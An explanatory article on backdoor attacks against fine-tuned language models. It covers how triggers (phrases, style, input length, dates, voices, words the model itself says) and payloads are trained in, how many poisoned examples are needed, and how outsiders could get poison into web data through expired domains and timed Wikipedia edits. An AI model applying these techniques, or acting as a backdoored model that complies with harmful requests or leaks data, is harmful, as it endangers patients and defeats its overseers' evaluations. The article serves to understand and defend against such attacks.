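# Backdoor attacks on fine-tuned language models in medicine and other high-stakes domains

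## What a backdoored language model is

A backdoored language model behaves normally until its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, which can be as specific as a rare word or as broad as a topic. The model then does something that somebody deliberately trained or edited it to do, such as producing a wrong diagnosis or a harmful command. This behaviour is called the payload. Some researchers call a backdoor a *trojan*.

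Backdoors matter outside computer security because hospitals, banks, law firms and software teams seldom build a language model from scratch. They take another organisation's model, adapt it with their own data, and use it. If that model already has a backdoor, the risk depends largely on whether the backdoor survives the adaptation and whether anyone would notice it.

### From web text to a hospital's own model

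Language models are trained in several rounds, and different people supply the data for each. In the largest round, pretraining, the developer gathers text in bulk, mostly from the public web, and adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until the model predicts the next word or word fragment well. In principle, anyone who can publish a web page can contribute to this text.

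A pretrained model continues text but makes a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further on example prompts with good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The examples come from employees, outside contractors and public datasets. The developer then does preference tuning, for which human raters compare answers and mark the better one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards institute NIST, describes a pipeline that uses these comparisons to train a separate reward model, which scores answers. The language model then answers new prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it towards answers that score well. A common shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a reward model.

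The developer then releases the model, either as a paid service or as an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, alter and share again. A hospital that wants to summarise discharge letters, or a bank that wants to sort complaints, picks a model, fine-tunes it on its own records, evaluates the result and connects it to its other software. The hospital supplies the data for this last round of training, but usually none of the data used before it. Someone else may also have trained the model further between the developer's release and the hospital's fine-tuning. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, hosts millions of them, and many are versions of another party's model that the uploader has trained further. A hospital looking for a model that already handles medical vocabulary may well download one of those.

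Much of this later training uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). The method freezes an original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two much smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes $W_0x + BAx$. On GPT-3, this cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000 and shrank the file that stores the result of the training from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

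An attacker could get in at any hand-over. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers by what they can reach: the fine-tuning data, the weights, a small add-on such as a LoRA file that others will download and merge, or only the upload form of a commercial fine-tuning service. The evidence for these routes varies. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier work had argued that tampering with public web text is practical, but that researchers have studied much less closely how an attacker would infiltrate the contractors who write fine-tuning data.

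### A definition and three measures

The usual way to plant a backdoor is to train on two kinds of example at once. Clean pairs $(x, y)$ consist of an ordinary prompt and the answer it ought to get. Triggered pairs $(x', y')$ consist of a prompt with the trigger in it and the answer the attacker wants. Training then looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\,\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{triggered}}\,\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'), y').$$

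Here $f_\theta$ is the model, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss (a number that grows as the model's output moves further from the target answer), $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over examples, and $\lambda$ sets how much the triggered examples count. *Backdoor4Good* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula in this form. A model is backdoored when both averages are low. A model without a backdoor has a low loss on clean pairs but a high loss on triggered pairs, because it still gives the right answer when the trigger is present. An inaccurate model has a high loss on clean pairs, so its users notice the errors.

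The formula describes the finished model, regardless of how it was made. Someone who edits the weights directly, without using any poisoned examples, also creates a backdoor under this definition if both losses are low.

Researchers mostly report results as rates rather than losses, and three rates are common. *Attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the payload. *Clean accuracy* is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. *Near-trigger accuracy* is the share of inputs with something similar to the trigger, but not the trigger itself, on which the model does not produce the payload.

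A hypothetical model reads emergency department notes and labels each patient urgent or routine. An attacker wants it to label urgent patients routine whenever an odd two-word phrase appears in the note. A tester who knows the phrase runs the model on 1,000 notes.

| Test notes | Number | Outcome | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger, urgent and routine patients mixed | 600 | 552 labelled correctly | Clean accuracy 92% |
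| Trigger added, all patients urgent | 200 | 190 labelled routine | Attack success rate 95% |
| Look-alike phrase added, all patients urgent | 200 | 184 labelled urgent | Near-trigger accuracy 92% |

All the triggered notes concern urgent patients, because labelling a routine patient routine would not show that the backdoor had fired. The 95% should be compared with a baseline of roughly 8%, since a model with no backdoor that errs on 8% of notes would label about 16 of those 200 urgent patients routine. The near-trigger figure matches the clean accuracy, so the look-alike phrase has no effect and the backdoor is precise. This precision helps the attacker, because a doctor will eventually discover by accident a backdoor that fires on similar phrases.

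A hospital that did not know the trigger phrase could measure only the top row of the table. Even if one note in a thousand contained the trigger, overall accuracy would drop by less than a tenth of a percentage point. This is the basic reason why ordinary evaluation can miss a backdoor, even when the hospital is careful. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, built a similar clinical language model, which classifies notes correctly without the trigger and puts them in a class of the attacker's choosing with it.

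Studies define "clean accuracy" differently, so their figures may not be comparable. In one set of experiments, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German, and they used the term for the share of untriggered outputs that stay in English. A model could score 100% on this measure even if all its answers were wrong.

### The same mechanism without an attacker

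The formula requires neither malice nor secrecy, so it also covers a model whose makers gave it a trigger openly and for a good reason. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* to learn whether safety evaluators could uncover an ability that a model has but does not show. For example, they trained a competent coding model to imitate the poor answers of a much smaller one unless the prompt contained a password, in which case it was to answer as well as it could. In the terms used above, the password is the trigger and competence is the payload. The models are trained in the same way as backdoored ones, except that the target answers in the clean pairs are deliberately poor.

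They then tried to restore the ability without the password, and often succeeded. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration could recover most of it. But they knew what kind of behaviour was hidden and trained on examples of it, so their result does not show that fine-tuning removes backdoors in general. The hospital would need to train on correct answers to notes that contain the trigger, and it cannot write those without knowing the trigger.

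Others use the mechanism in products. The *Backdoor4Good* benchmark, by Li and colleagues, includes a trigger that puts a model into a stricter safety mode, one that unlocks restricted answers for authorised staff, and one that makes the model identify its owner, as a kind of watermark. Terminology in the field is inconsistent, and the NIST glossary includes malice in its definition of *trojan*. It seems clearer to use "backdoor" for the mechanism and "backdoor attack" for cases where somebody plants one against the interests of the people who will rely on the model, without telling them.

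### What a backdoor is not

Several other attacks can produce the same symptoms as a backdoor but call for different defences. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, untrusted text adds instructions to the legitimate ones. For example, a referral letter might contain a line telling the model to ignore the patient's allergies. This works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Neither attack requires access to the model's training.

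A backdoor is harder to distinguish from a jailbreak when its payload is to break a rule. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned one of Meta's Llama models to refuse harmful requests as usual but to comply when a trigger followed them. To someone watching the conversation, that looks exactly like a jailbreak. A reasonable test is to try the same input on a copy of the model from before the tampering, where a jailbreak would probably still work but the trigger would be meaningless text.

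Untriggered poisoning also corrupts the training, but it makes the model wrong on some subject for every user, as when false medical claims get into the training data. A tester who asks about that subject will see the error, whereas a backdoor stays hidden unless the trigger is present. Training can also change a model's behavior in harmful ways without an attacker. In their survey of fine-tuning, Li and colleagues use a separate category, "safety alignment drift", for further training that shifts a model's willingness to refuse, and they found that entirely benign fine-tuning examples can cause it.

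Finally, a backdoor can be confused with malicious code inside a model file. Many people still share models in Python's *pickle* format, which can run arbitrary commands on the user's computer when the model is loaded. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* describes two malicious pickle files that the site's scanner had missed. Hugging Face removed them soon after a security firm reported them. This is ordinary malware, and it does its harm before the model produces any text. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) discusses a safer format, Safetensors, as one remedy. Safetensors stores only the model's weights, so it keeps out this kind of malware but does not stop a backdoor, which is in the weights themselves.

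### From road signs to language models

NIST's taxonomy credits the first backdoor poisoning attack to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which studied image classifiers. In its scenario, a customer pays someone else to train a network and accepts it if it reaches a target accuracy on test images that the trainer never sees. A malicious trainer therefore has to meet that target while making the network give different outputs on images with the trigger. In the paper's best-known example, a classifier of American road signs recognised a stop sign normally but classified it as a speed limit sign when it had a sticker on it. The backdoor lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than one percentage point. It also partly survived when the network was retrained to read Swedish signs, where the trigger reduced accuracy by 25% on average.

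In that retraining experiment survival was more or less a side effect. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, made it the objective, and did so for language models. Their attacker publishes pretrained weights, and the victim downloads them and fine-tunes them. The attacker wants weights that satisfy

$$\theta_P = \arg\min_\theta\, \mathcal{L}_P(\mathrm{FT}(\theta)),$$

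where FT stands for whatever fine-tuning the victim will do and $\mathcal{L}_P$ is the loss on triggered inputs. What has to be low, in other words, is the triggered loss of a model that does not exist yet and that the attacker will never handle.

They tried this on BERT, a small language model by present standards, which the victim fine-tuned to label film reviews as positive or negative. After fine-tuning, the backdoored model labelled all the negative reviews containing the trigger as positive, compared with 4.2% for a model fine-tuned from unmodified weights. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews was 93.1%, compared with 92.9% for the unmodified model. The attacker in this test knew the victim's fine-tuning dataset. When the attacker had only a different collection of film reviews, the backdoored model still labelled 99.8% of the triggered negative reviews as positive. These results come from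 a model that chooses between two labels, and a model that writes free text and has gone through several more rounds of training is a harder target.

### The four premises of the threat

The claim that backdoors are a general threat to fine-tuned models in medicine and other high-stakes work combines four claims, and it holds only if all four are true.

1. **Planting.** An attacker with realistic access, to some of the data or to weights that others will download, can put a backdoor into a model of the kind people now use.
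2. **Survival.** The backdoor still works after the training that comes later, which includes the adopter's own fine-tuning and perhaps, as the *Sleeper Agents* study of 2024 suggested, a developer's safety training. The measure for this is persistence: the attack success rate after further clean training, divided by the rate before it. If the invented triage model fell from 95% to 57%, its persistence would be 0.6.
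3. **Concealment.** The people who adopt the model do not find the backdoor, either through ordinary evaluation or with tools built to look for one.
4. **Harm.** The trigger actually turns up in use, and the payload then does serious damage before a person or another system stops it. For the triage model, that depends on whether a nurse also reads the note.

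## What can serve as a trigger

Some triggers appear only when the attacker inserts them, while others occur in ordinary work without anyone's help. Here is an invented note from a British hospital, which the hypothetical triage model has to label urgent or routine:

> Thank you for seeing this pleasant 67-year-old man. Chest tightness since 6 a.m., known angina. BP 148/92, temperature 37.1 °C, glucose 9.4 mmol/L. Takes aspirin and a statin. Wife says he looks grey.

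An attacker could train a model to react to a stock polite phrase in the first sentence of a clinical note, the unit of a glucose reading, or the length of the note. A nurse would see nothing wrong with any of these.

### Who supplies the trigger

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts backdoors by who triggers them. In the traditional kind, the attacker enters the trigger, and the main victim is the company that runs the model. In a more recent kind, the trigger is something ordinary users type, such as a politician's name, and these users are the victims because they receive propaganda or false information without knowing why.

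A trigger can also come from the environment, meaning anything the surrounding software gives the model, such as today's date, a retrieved document, or the file path where a command-line agent is working. It can also come from the model itself, because a chatbot's earlier answers stay in the conversation and the model processes them again at every turn.

How much access an attacker needs depends on who puts the trigger into the input. An attacker who has to insert a rare string into a patient's record needs access to the model's training and later to the record. If the trigger is something doctors write anyway, the attacker needs access only to the training but has little control over which patients are affected.

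| Trigger | What a reader of the input would notice | Usual supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word or meaningless string | Something plainly out of place | Attacker |
| Fixed phrase or sentence | An odd but readable phrase | Attacker |
| Sentence structure or writing style | Perhaps stilted wording | Attacker, sometimes a user |
| Topic, name or everyday words | Nothing | User |
| Date | Nothing | Environment |
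| A particular person's voice | Nothing in the transcript | User |
| Length of the input | Nothing | User or environment |
| Word in the model's earlier answer | Nothing in the user's messages | Model, often after a leading question |

### From odd strings to ordinary text

Early attacks on language models mostly used rare words or meaningless strings. A model learns these triggers easily because hardly any clean examples contain them and teach a different response, but they also stand out. A fixed phrase is a little less conspicuous. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model trained to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The poisoned examples begin with a short, odd phrase, and their target answers agree with whatever the user suggested. The model answers about 88% of ordinary questions correctly but agrees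 with the user's mistake almost every time the phrase is present. Developers can also plant a phrase earlier, during pretraining. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, an open model that acquired a harmless backdoor this way. A Latin phrase of nine tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) makes it switch from English to French.

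From about 2021, researchers looked for triggers with no telltale word. Some used a particular sentence structure. Others, according to *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024), used software to rewrite text in a distinctive style that served as the trigger. Wang and colleagues tested biblical, Shakespearean and poetic styles. These attacks showed that a model can learn a trigger spread across a whole text, although a reader would almost certainly notice a referral letter in Shakespearean English. *Lethe* (2025) calls such backdoors "triggerless", which is confusing because the structure or style is the trigger.

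An attacker does not need to disguise a trigger that users produce themselves. *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) used grammatical mistakes in users' queries to make a search system return the attacker's text. Users can also set off a backdoor by raising a topic, and the trigger can be quite specific. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), one backdoor responds to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter but not to a plain question about the title of the fourth book.

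Dates differ from other triggers because they can switch a backdoor on for everyone at once. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier designs that use them. In *Sleeper Agents*, the model's behaviour depends on the year stated in the prompt, and in *Sleeper Cell*, a model that operates other software behaves normally until a set time. If the software supplies the real date, a hospital that tests the model before the trigger date will not find the backdoor, however many notes it uses.

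The trigger can be a person's voice. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, trained speech recognition models to replace the transcript whenever one actress spoke. They needed only two minutes of her real speech, plus 18 minutes generated by a voice-cloning program. On recordings not used in training, the backdoor worked 90% of the time in one model and 97% in another, and it misfired on 1.7% and 0% of other speakers' clips. The 90% is an average over three training runs with widely different results. Fine-tuning on clean data removed the backdoor, but until then nothing in a transcript showed what had triggered it.

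### The length of the input

A trigger can be independent of the input's content. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, May 2026) showed that a model can learn to misbehave when its input reaches a certain length.

This is possible because of how models keep track of word order. Attention, the operation that relates each token to the others, ignores order by itself, so it could not distinguish "the nurse called the doctor" from "the doctor called the nurse". Developers therefore build position into the calculation. Many open-weight models use rotary position embedding, which rotates the vectors for each token by angles proportional to the token's position. Let $q$ and $k$ be the vectors that the model compares when it relates a token at position $m$ to one at position $n$, and let $R_m$ and $R_n$ be the rotations for those positions. The comparison then gives

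$$(R_m q)^\top (R_n k) = q^\top R_{n-m}\,k,$$

which depends on the distance between the two tokens and not on where the pair stands in the text. A longer text contains larger distances. Its length therefore affects the model's internal calculations, and training can attach a payload to that effect.

Wen and colleagues tested three length triggers: a length at or above a threshold, within a band, or exactly equal to one value. Their poisoned examples were ordinary, coherent texts of the right length with the wrong answer attached. They did not pad short texts with filler, because the model might have learned to recognise the filler instead. In the basic experiment, four open-weight models with roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters sorted news articles into topics, and the payload was one fixed topic. Each trigger produced that topic for more than 96% of triggered articles, whereas an unmodified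 model would choose it for about 25%. In the one model for which they give full figures, clean accuracy fell from 91.7% to 91.0% with the exact-length trigger.

They then tested whether the model was using the distance between tokens. They took a model with a threshold of 90 tokens, gave it articles of only 30 to 60 tokens, and altered the position numbers without changing the text. When they added 40 or 80 to every position, the model still chose the attacker's topic 24% of the time, about as often as that topic really occurred. Adding 50 dummy tokens that the attention calculation skips also had no effect. Doubling the distances between tokens raised the rate to 82%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. This is good evidence that the trigger is the spread of positions among the tokens the model attends to, and not some incidental feature of long articles.

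The standard experiments used 300 poisoned examples alongside 3,000 clean ones. With only 90 poisoned examples, the average attack success rate was still 91%, give or take 8 points. But the clean data in these runs contained few texts that contradicted the backdoor, whereas a hospital's own data would include many long notes with correct labels. When Wen and colleagues added 100 clean examples that met the length condition, success fell to 78% for the exact-length trigger and 95% for the length-threshold trigger. They tested no more than 100, so it is unclear how well the backdoor would work if correctly labelled long notes greatly outnumbered the poisoned ones.

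A conversation can also trigger a backdoor just by getting long enough. In another experiment, the payload was a command to email the conversation to an outside address. Below 500 tokens, the model produced the command with the right contents in 1 of 100 trials. Between 500 and 700 tokens it did so in 37% of 46 trials, and from 700 tokens in 75% of 32 trials. A conversation reaches 700 tokens after about 500 words, so a patient describing symptoms to a chatbot could get there in a few minutes. But Wen and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. They counted a leak as correct if just the first 30 tokens of the email matched the conversation, and they did not assume that any software would send it.

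Researchers also tested whether later training would remove a length trigger. They trained a model on coding tasks so that long inputs made it reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from the company that runs it. Further training on news classification cut the attack success rate from near 100% to about 40%. The retrained model classified news as accurately as one that had never had the backdoor (91.6% against 91.7%), so its accuracy would have given its new owner no reason to suspect one.

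### A word in the model's own answer

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (October 2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, put the trigger in the model's own answer instead of the user's messages. They chose the word "dormant", which comes up naturally in answers about volcanoes and bank accounts. An attacker first asks a harmless question that is likely to make the model use the word. When the attacker then makes a harmful request, the model complies because the word is already in the conversation. A filter that inspects only the user's messages will find no trigger.

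The training data was mostly ordinary conversations, plus matched pairs of conversations with the same first question and the same harmful request. In one conversation of each pair, the model's first answer contained the word and its second answer complied. In the other, the first answer said much the same without the word, and the second answer refused. The word was therefore the main clue the model could use to tell the two apart.

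Across four models, Zhang and colleagues report success rates of 84% to 100%, but these rates count only conversations in which the trigger word had appeared. With a varied set of opening questions, the word appeared in 22% to 65% of first answers. Multiplying the two rates gives success in about 22% to 64% of all conversations. Five hand-picked questions produced the word every time, so the higher figures are fair for an attacker who is talking to the model. They give little indication of how often an innocent user would set off the trigger by accident. The tests also covered only two-turn conversations.

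### Why triggers are rarely exact

Most triggers don't have to be reproduced exactly to work. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that partial and corrupted versions often activate a backdoor at high rates, and that in some models a single token of the original is enough. This also makes backdoors easier to scan for, because a scanner only has to find something close to the trigger.

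In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) made ten variants of each trigger by splitting words into syllables or groups of letters, and found that variants could also elicit harmful answers. They also moved the original triggers around in the prompt. One backdoor worked on 66% of prompts with the trigger at the beginning and 18% with it at the end, so their figures only partly support their conclusion that position hardly matters.

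The looseness probably comes from the training data. Typical poisoned examples contain the whole trigger and typical clean examples contain nothing like it, so the model doesn't learn how close a match has to be. Length triggers are also loose because rotary position embedding changes smoothly from one position to the next. When Wen and colleagues set a threshold of 64 tokens for revealing the system prompt, the model revealed it in 15% of trials at 60 tokens and reached 100% only at 67.

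Attackers can sharpen the boundary by adding harmless examples just short of the threshold, but doing so also lowered the highest success rate. They can also make a trigger work across a wider range of strengths, at least in image classifiers. In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, training on a mixture of strong and faint versions of a visual trigger raised the lowest success rate across different strengths from 11% to 93%.

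Loose triggers, which similar phrases can also set off, cause far more accidental activations than the frequency of the exact phrase would suggest. Suppose a backdoor fires on 95% of notes with the exact phrase and 20% of notes with a similar phrase. If the exact phrase occurs in one note in 10,000 and similar phrases occur in one in 100, the backdoor will fire about once on the exact phrase and 20 times on similar phrases in every 10,000 notes. Any of these activations could injure a patient or reveal the backdoor.

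### The attacker's trade-off

An attacker wants a trigger that looks ordinary but does not occur too often, and these two aims conflict. Zhang and colleagues chose "dormant" by counting words in three collections of chatbot conversations, where it occurred in 0.02% to 0.19% of exchanges. "Petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, was much rarer, but it is hard to get a model to say it without asking suspicious questions. Such counts apply only to the setting they come from. For example, "recessive", an alternative trigger in their experiments, is uncommon in general conversation but routine in a genetics clinic.

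Attackers can reduce accidental activations by requiring several ordinary words together. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) used words that carers of people with Alzheimer's disease might type, either alone, such as the drug name "donepezil", or in combinations such as "memory" with "care". One-word triggers misfired on 0.8% to 1.2% of general queries, and triggers of two or three words on 0.1% to 0.3%. The longer triggers were also slightly more reliable when all their words were present, but fewer real queries contain every word, so the attack has less reach. Misfire rates would probably be higher in a dementia service than on general queries, because users would often type "memory" and "care" together.

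Triggers that combine two conditions are harder to train when one is more conspicuous than the other. Wen and colleagues tried to train a backdoor that required both a meaningless string and a minimum length, but at first the model responded to the string alone. They had to add many harmless examples that met only one condition, with lengths close to the threshold, before the backdoor activated only when both conditions were met.

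The invented clinical note shows how much a trigger's effect depends on where it is used. Suppose a hospital processes 10,000 notes, half the patients are urgent whatever the trigger, and the backdoor raises the share of urgent patients labelled routine from 8% to 95%. The frequencies in the table are also invented.

| Trigger | Notes that contain it | Extra urgent patients labelled routine | Fall in overall accuracy |
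|---|---|---|---|
| "This pleasant" man or woman | 200 | 174 × 0.5 = 87 | About 1 point |
| Glucose in mmol/L, British hospital | 4,000 | 1,740 | About 17 points |
| Glucose in mmol/L, American hospital | 10 | 4 | Less than 0.1 point |
| Note of 700 tokens or more | 500 | 218 | About 2 points |

The unit trigger would be useless to an attacker in Britain, where laboratories normally report glucose in mmol/L, because the backdoor would activate so often that the model would fail its first evaluation. In the United States, where mg/dL is usual, the same backdoor would affect a handful of patients, perhaps visitors with foreign records. The stock phrase does more damage but is hard to detect from accuracy alone, because chance shifts a 92% score by about one point either way in a test of 1,000 notes. The length trigger might do more harm than its row suggests, since long notes probably describe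 complicated patients, and a model that learned the threshold imprecisely would also respond to some notes just below it.

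## Planting a backdoor through training data

To make the triage model label urgent patients as routine whenever a note says "this pleasant man" or "this pleasant woman", an attacker has to get wrongly labelled notes into its training data. How hard this is depends on how many notes the attacker needs and who supplies the data. Researchers used to give that number as a percentage of the training set, which made large models look fairly safe, because a small percentage of a huge dataset is still a lot of text.

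### How training ties the payload to the trigger

Training on each poisoned note adjusts the model's weights slightly, making it more likely to answer "routine" for similar notes. But the model could link that answer to any of the note's features. Suppose all the attacker's notes describe chest pain and contain the stock phrase. The model could learn to treat chest pain as routine, which doctors would soon notice, or it could learn to treat the phrase as a signal, which is the backdoor. Treating all chest pain as routine would conflict with correctly labelled chest pain notes that lack the phrase, so training on those notes as well favours the backdoor.

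Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that the contrast between poisoned and clean examples can matter more than the amount of poison. They told a small open model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pass on a trait to a copy of itself through unrelated data. A copy fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate was at most 4%.

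Adding correctly labelled data also strengthened a backdoor in an image classifier, where no trait passes between copies. The poison was 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label 7. At first, the patch made the classifier mistake other digits for a 7 9.8% of the time. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%.

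Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model, and a version with only two weights is enough to show the idea. Let $a$ be the credit that the task receives (continuing number lists, say) and $b$ the credit that the trigger receives. The $n_p$ poisoned examples contain both and show the trait, while the $n_c$ clean examples contain only the task and do not show it. Training minimises

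$$n_p(1-a-b)^2 + n_c a^2 + \rho\,(a^2 + k b^2),$$

where the last term penalises large weights and $k>1$ makes the trigger costlier to use than the task. At the minimum,

$$\frac{a}{b} = \frac{k\rho}{\rho + n_c}.$$

Without clean examples, the task gets $k$ times as much credit as the trigger. As clean examples accumulate, $a$ falls to zero and $b$ approaches $n_p/(n_p + k\rho)$. That limit depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. A neural network is far more complicated than this, but Clarke and colleagues found that a minimum number of poisoned examples was necessary. In an experiment with archaic bird names, one model trained on 600 poisoned examples and a large clean set adopted a nineteenth-century persona in 77% of its answers to Michael. With 100 poisoned examples in a training set of the same size, the figure was 8%.

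A hospital that buys labelled notes could therefore run a trial fine-tuning on those notes alone, see nothing harmful, and then activate the poison by mixing them with its own correctly labelled notes. Most attackers would include the contrasting clean examples themselves rather than rely on the buyer's data.

### A fixed number of documents

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues tested whether a backdoor attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget efficiently, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination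 three times.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens, so the payload was gibberish. To test the backdoor, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so it is low for fluent prose and high for nonsense. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100, the attack failed at every size. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at similar stages of training, when they had seen about the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text.

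The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. The table compares this total with the amount of training data for each model size. The last column shows how many documents an attacker would have needed if the attack had required the same share of poisoned training data that worked on the smallest model.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed at a constant 0.0035% |
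|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |
| 500 billion (not tested) | 11 trillion | 0.000004% | 229,000 |

If success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data, a developer can't make poisoning harder just by training on more text. The attacker's work stays the same as the dataset grows, and a bigger dataset takes in more pages where somebody could put the poison. Earlier experiments had given the attacker 0.1% of the data, which for the model in the last row would mean about 6.5 million documents of this length. However, the last row is an extrapolation to 40 times more data than the largest run, and 250 is not a universal threshold. It is the middle of the three numbers that Souly and colleagues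 tried, so the threshold for this payload is somewhere between 100 and 250.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present, by mixing equal numbers of harmful requests with and without the trigger into ordinary instructions. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. A formula they fitted to the results implies that this increase raises the number needed for 80% success from about 30 to about 34, although they warn that other formulas would fit nearly as well.

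The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's commercial service, and it needed more poisoned examples than Llama to start complying with harmful requests. In a second GPT-3.5 experiment, the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. The success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, mattered much more than dataset size. When the researchers cut it to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90. A data contractor would not normally control the learning rate, so even an attacker who knows these results can't be sure how many examples to write.

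### Where the rule of a fixed number stops

The triggers in these experiments were strings that practically never occur in clean text. Adding clean text therefore does not contradict the backdoor, which is probably why the amount matters so little. With an everyday trigger, clean text can contradict it. If a hospital has 100,000 correctly labelled notes and 2% of them contain "this pleasant", an attacker who adds 250 poisoned notes with the phrase has 2,000 correctly labelled ones to outweigh. Only 11% of the notes with the phrase then teach the payload, and a model that learned those proportions would rarely produce it. Wen and colleagues saw a milder form of this effect when they added correctly labelled long texts to the data for their length trigger. The attacker's trade-off between ordinary and rare triggers therefore also affects how many poisoned examples are needed, and the figure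 of 250 applies to rare triggers.

The rule also doesn't apply to poisoning meant to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much a model's predictions of clean text deteriorate as the poisoned share $\varepsilon$ rises. The deterioration roughly followed a power law, $C\varepsilon^a$, where $C$ and $a$ vary with model size and training time. Every clean document counteracts this kind of poison, so it makes sense that the damage depends on the poisoned share.

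Souly and colleagues also chose simple payloads, gibberish and a change of language, because these are easy to measure during pretraining. A wrong diagnosis that sounds right is a subtler behavior to learn, and they leave open whether it would take more examples. When they put more poisoned examples in each batch (the group of examples behind one update of the weights), the model needed more of them in total, perhaps because learning the backdoor takes a certain number of separate updates.

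Clean pretraining after the last poisoned document slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. How quickly it weakened depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned documents, but they tested only three mixtures and could not explain the pattern. In one run the backdoor also became more precise as it weakened, because the model quickly stopped reacting to phrases similar to the trigger. An attacker whose documents come early in training may therefore have a backdoor that works less often and is harder to find by accident.

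Souly and colleagues tested their poisoned models with a small simulation of post-training, not a realistic version. Fine-tuning the models to answer German questions in English brought the attack success rate close to zero in one model and below 30% in GPT-3.5. Other attacks have lasted longer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned up to 0.1% of 100 billion pretraining tokens, and the backdoor persisted in the finished command-line agent. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes a targeted poisoning attack on a reasoning model's fine-tuning data that still succeeded more than half the time after DPO on clean data.

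### Getting text from the web into a training set

In most poisoning experiments, the researchers add poisoned examples to the dataset directly. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could get them in. One uses the fact that some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, so everyone who uses the dataset has to download the images again. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the old addresses. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a popular dataset of this kind.

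The second way was through snapshots of Wikipedia, which developers use as training data. Wikipedia made these twice a month by copying articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would copy a given article, mostly to within about half an hour. A false edit made just before that moment would permanently stay in the snapshot, even if an editor quickly removed it from the live page, as editors usually do. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

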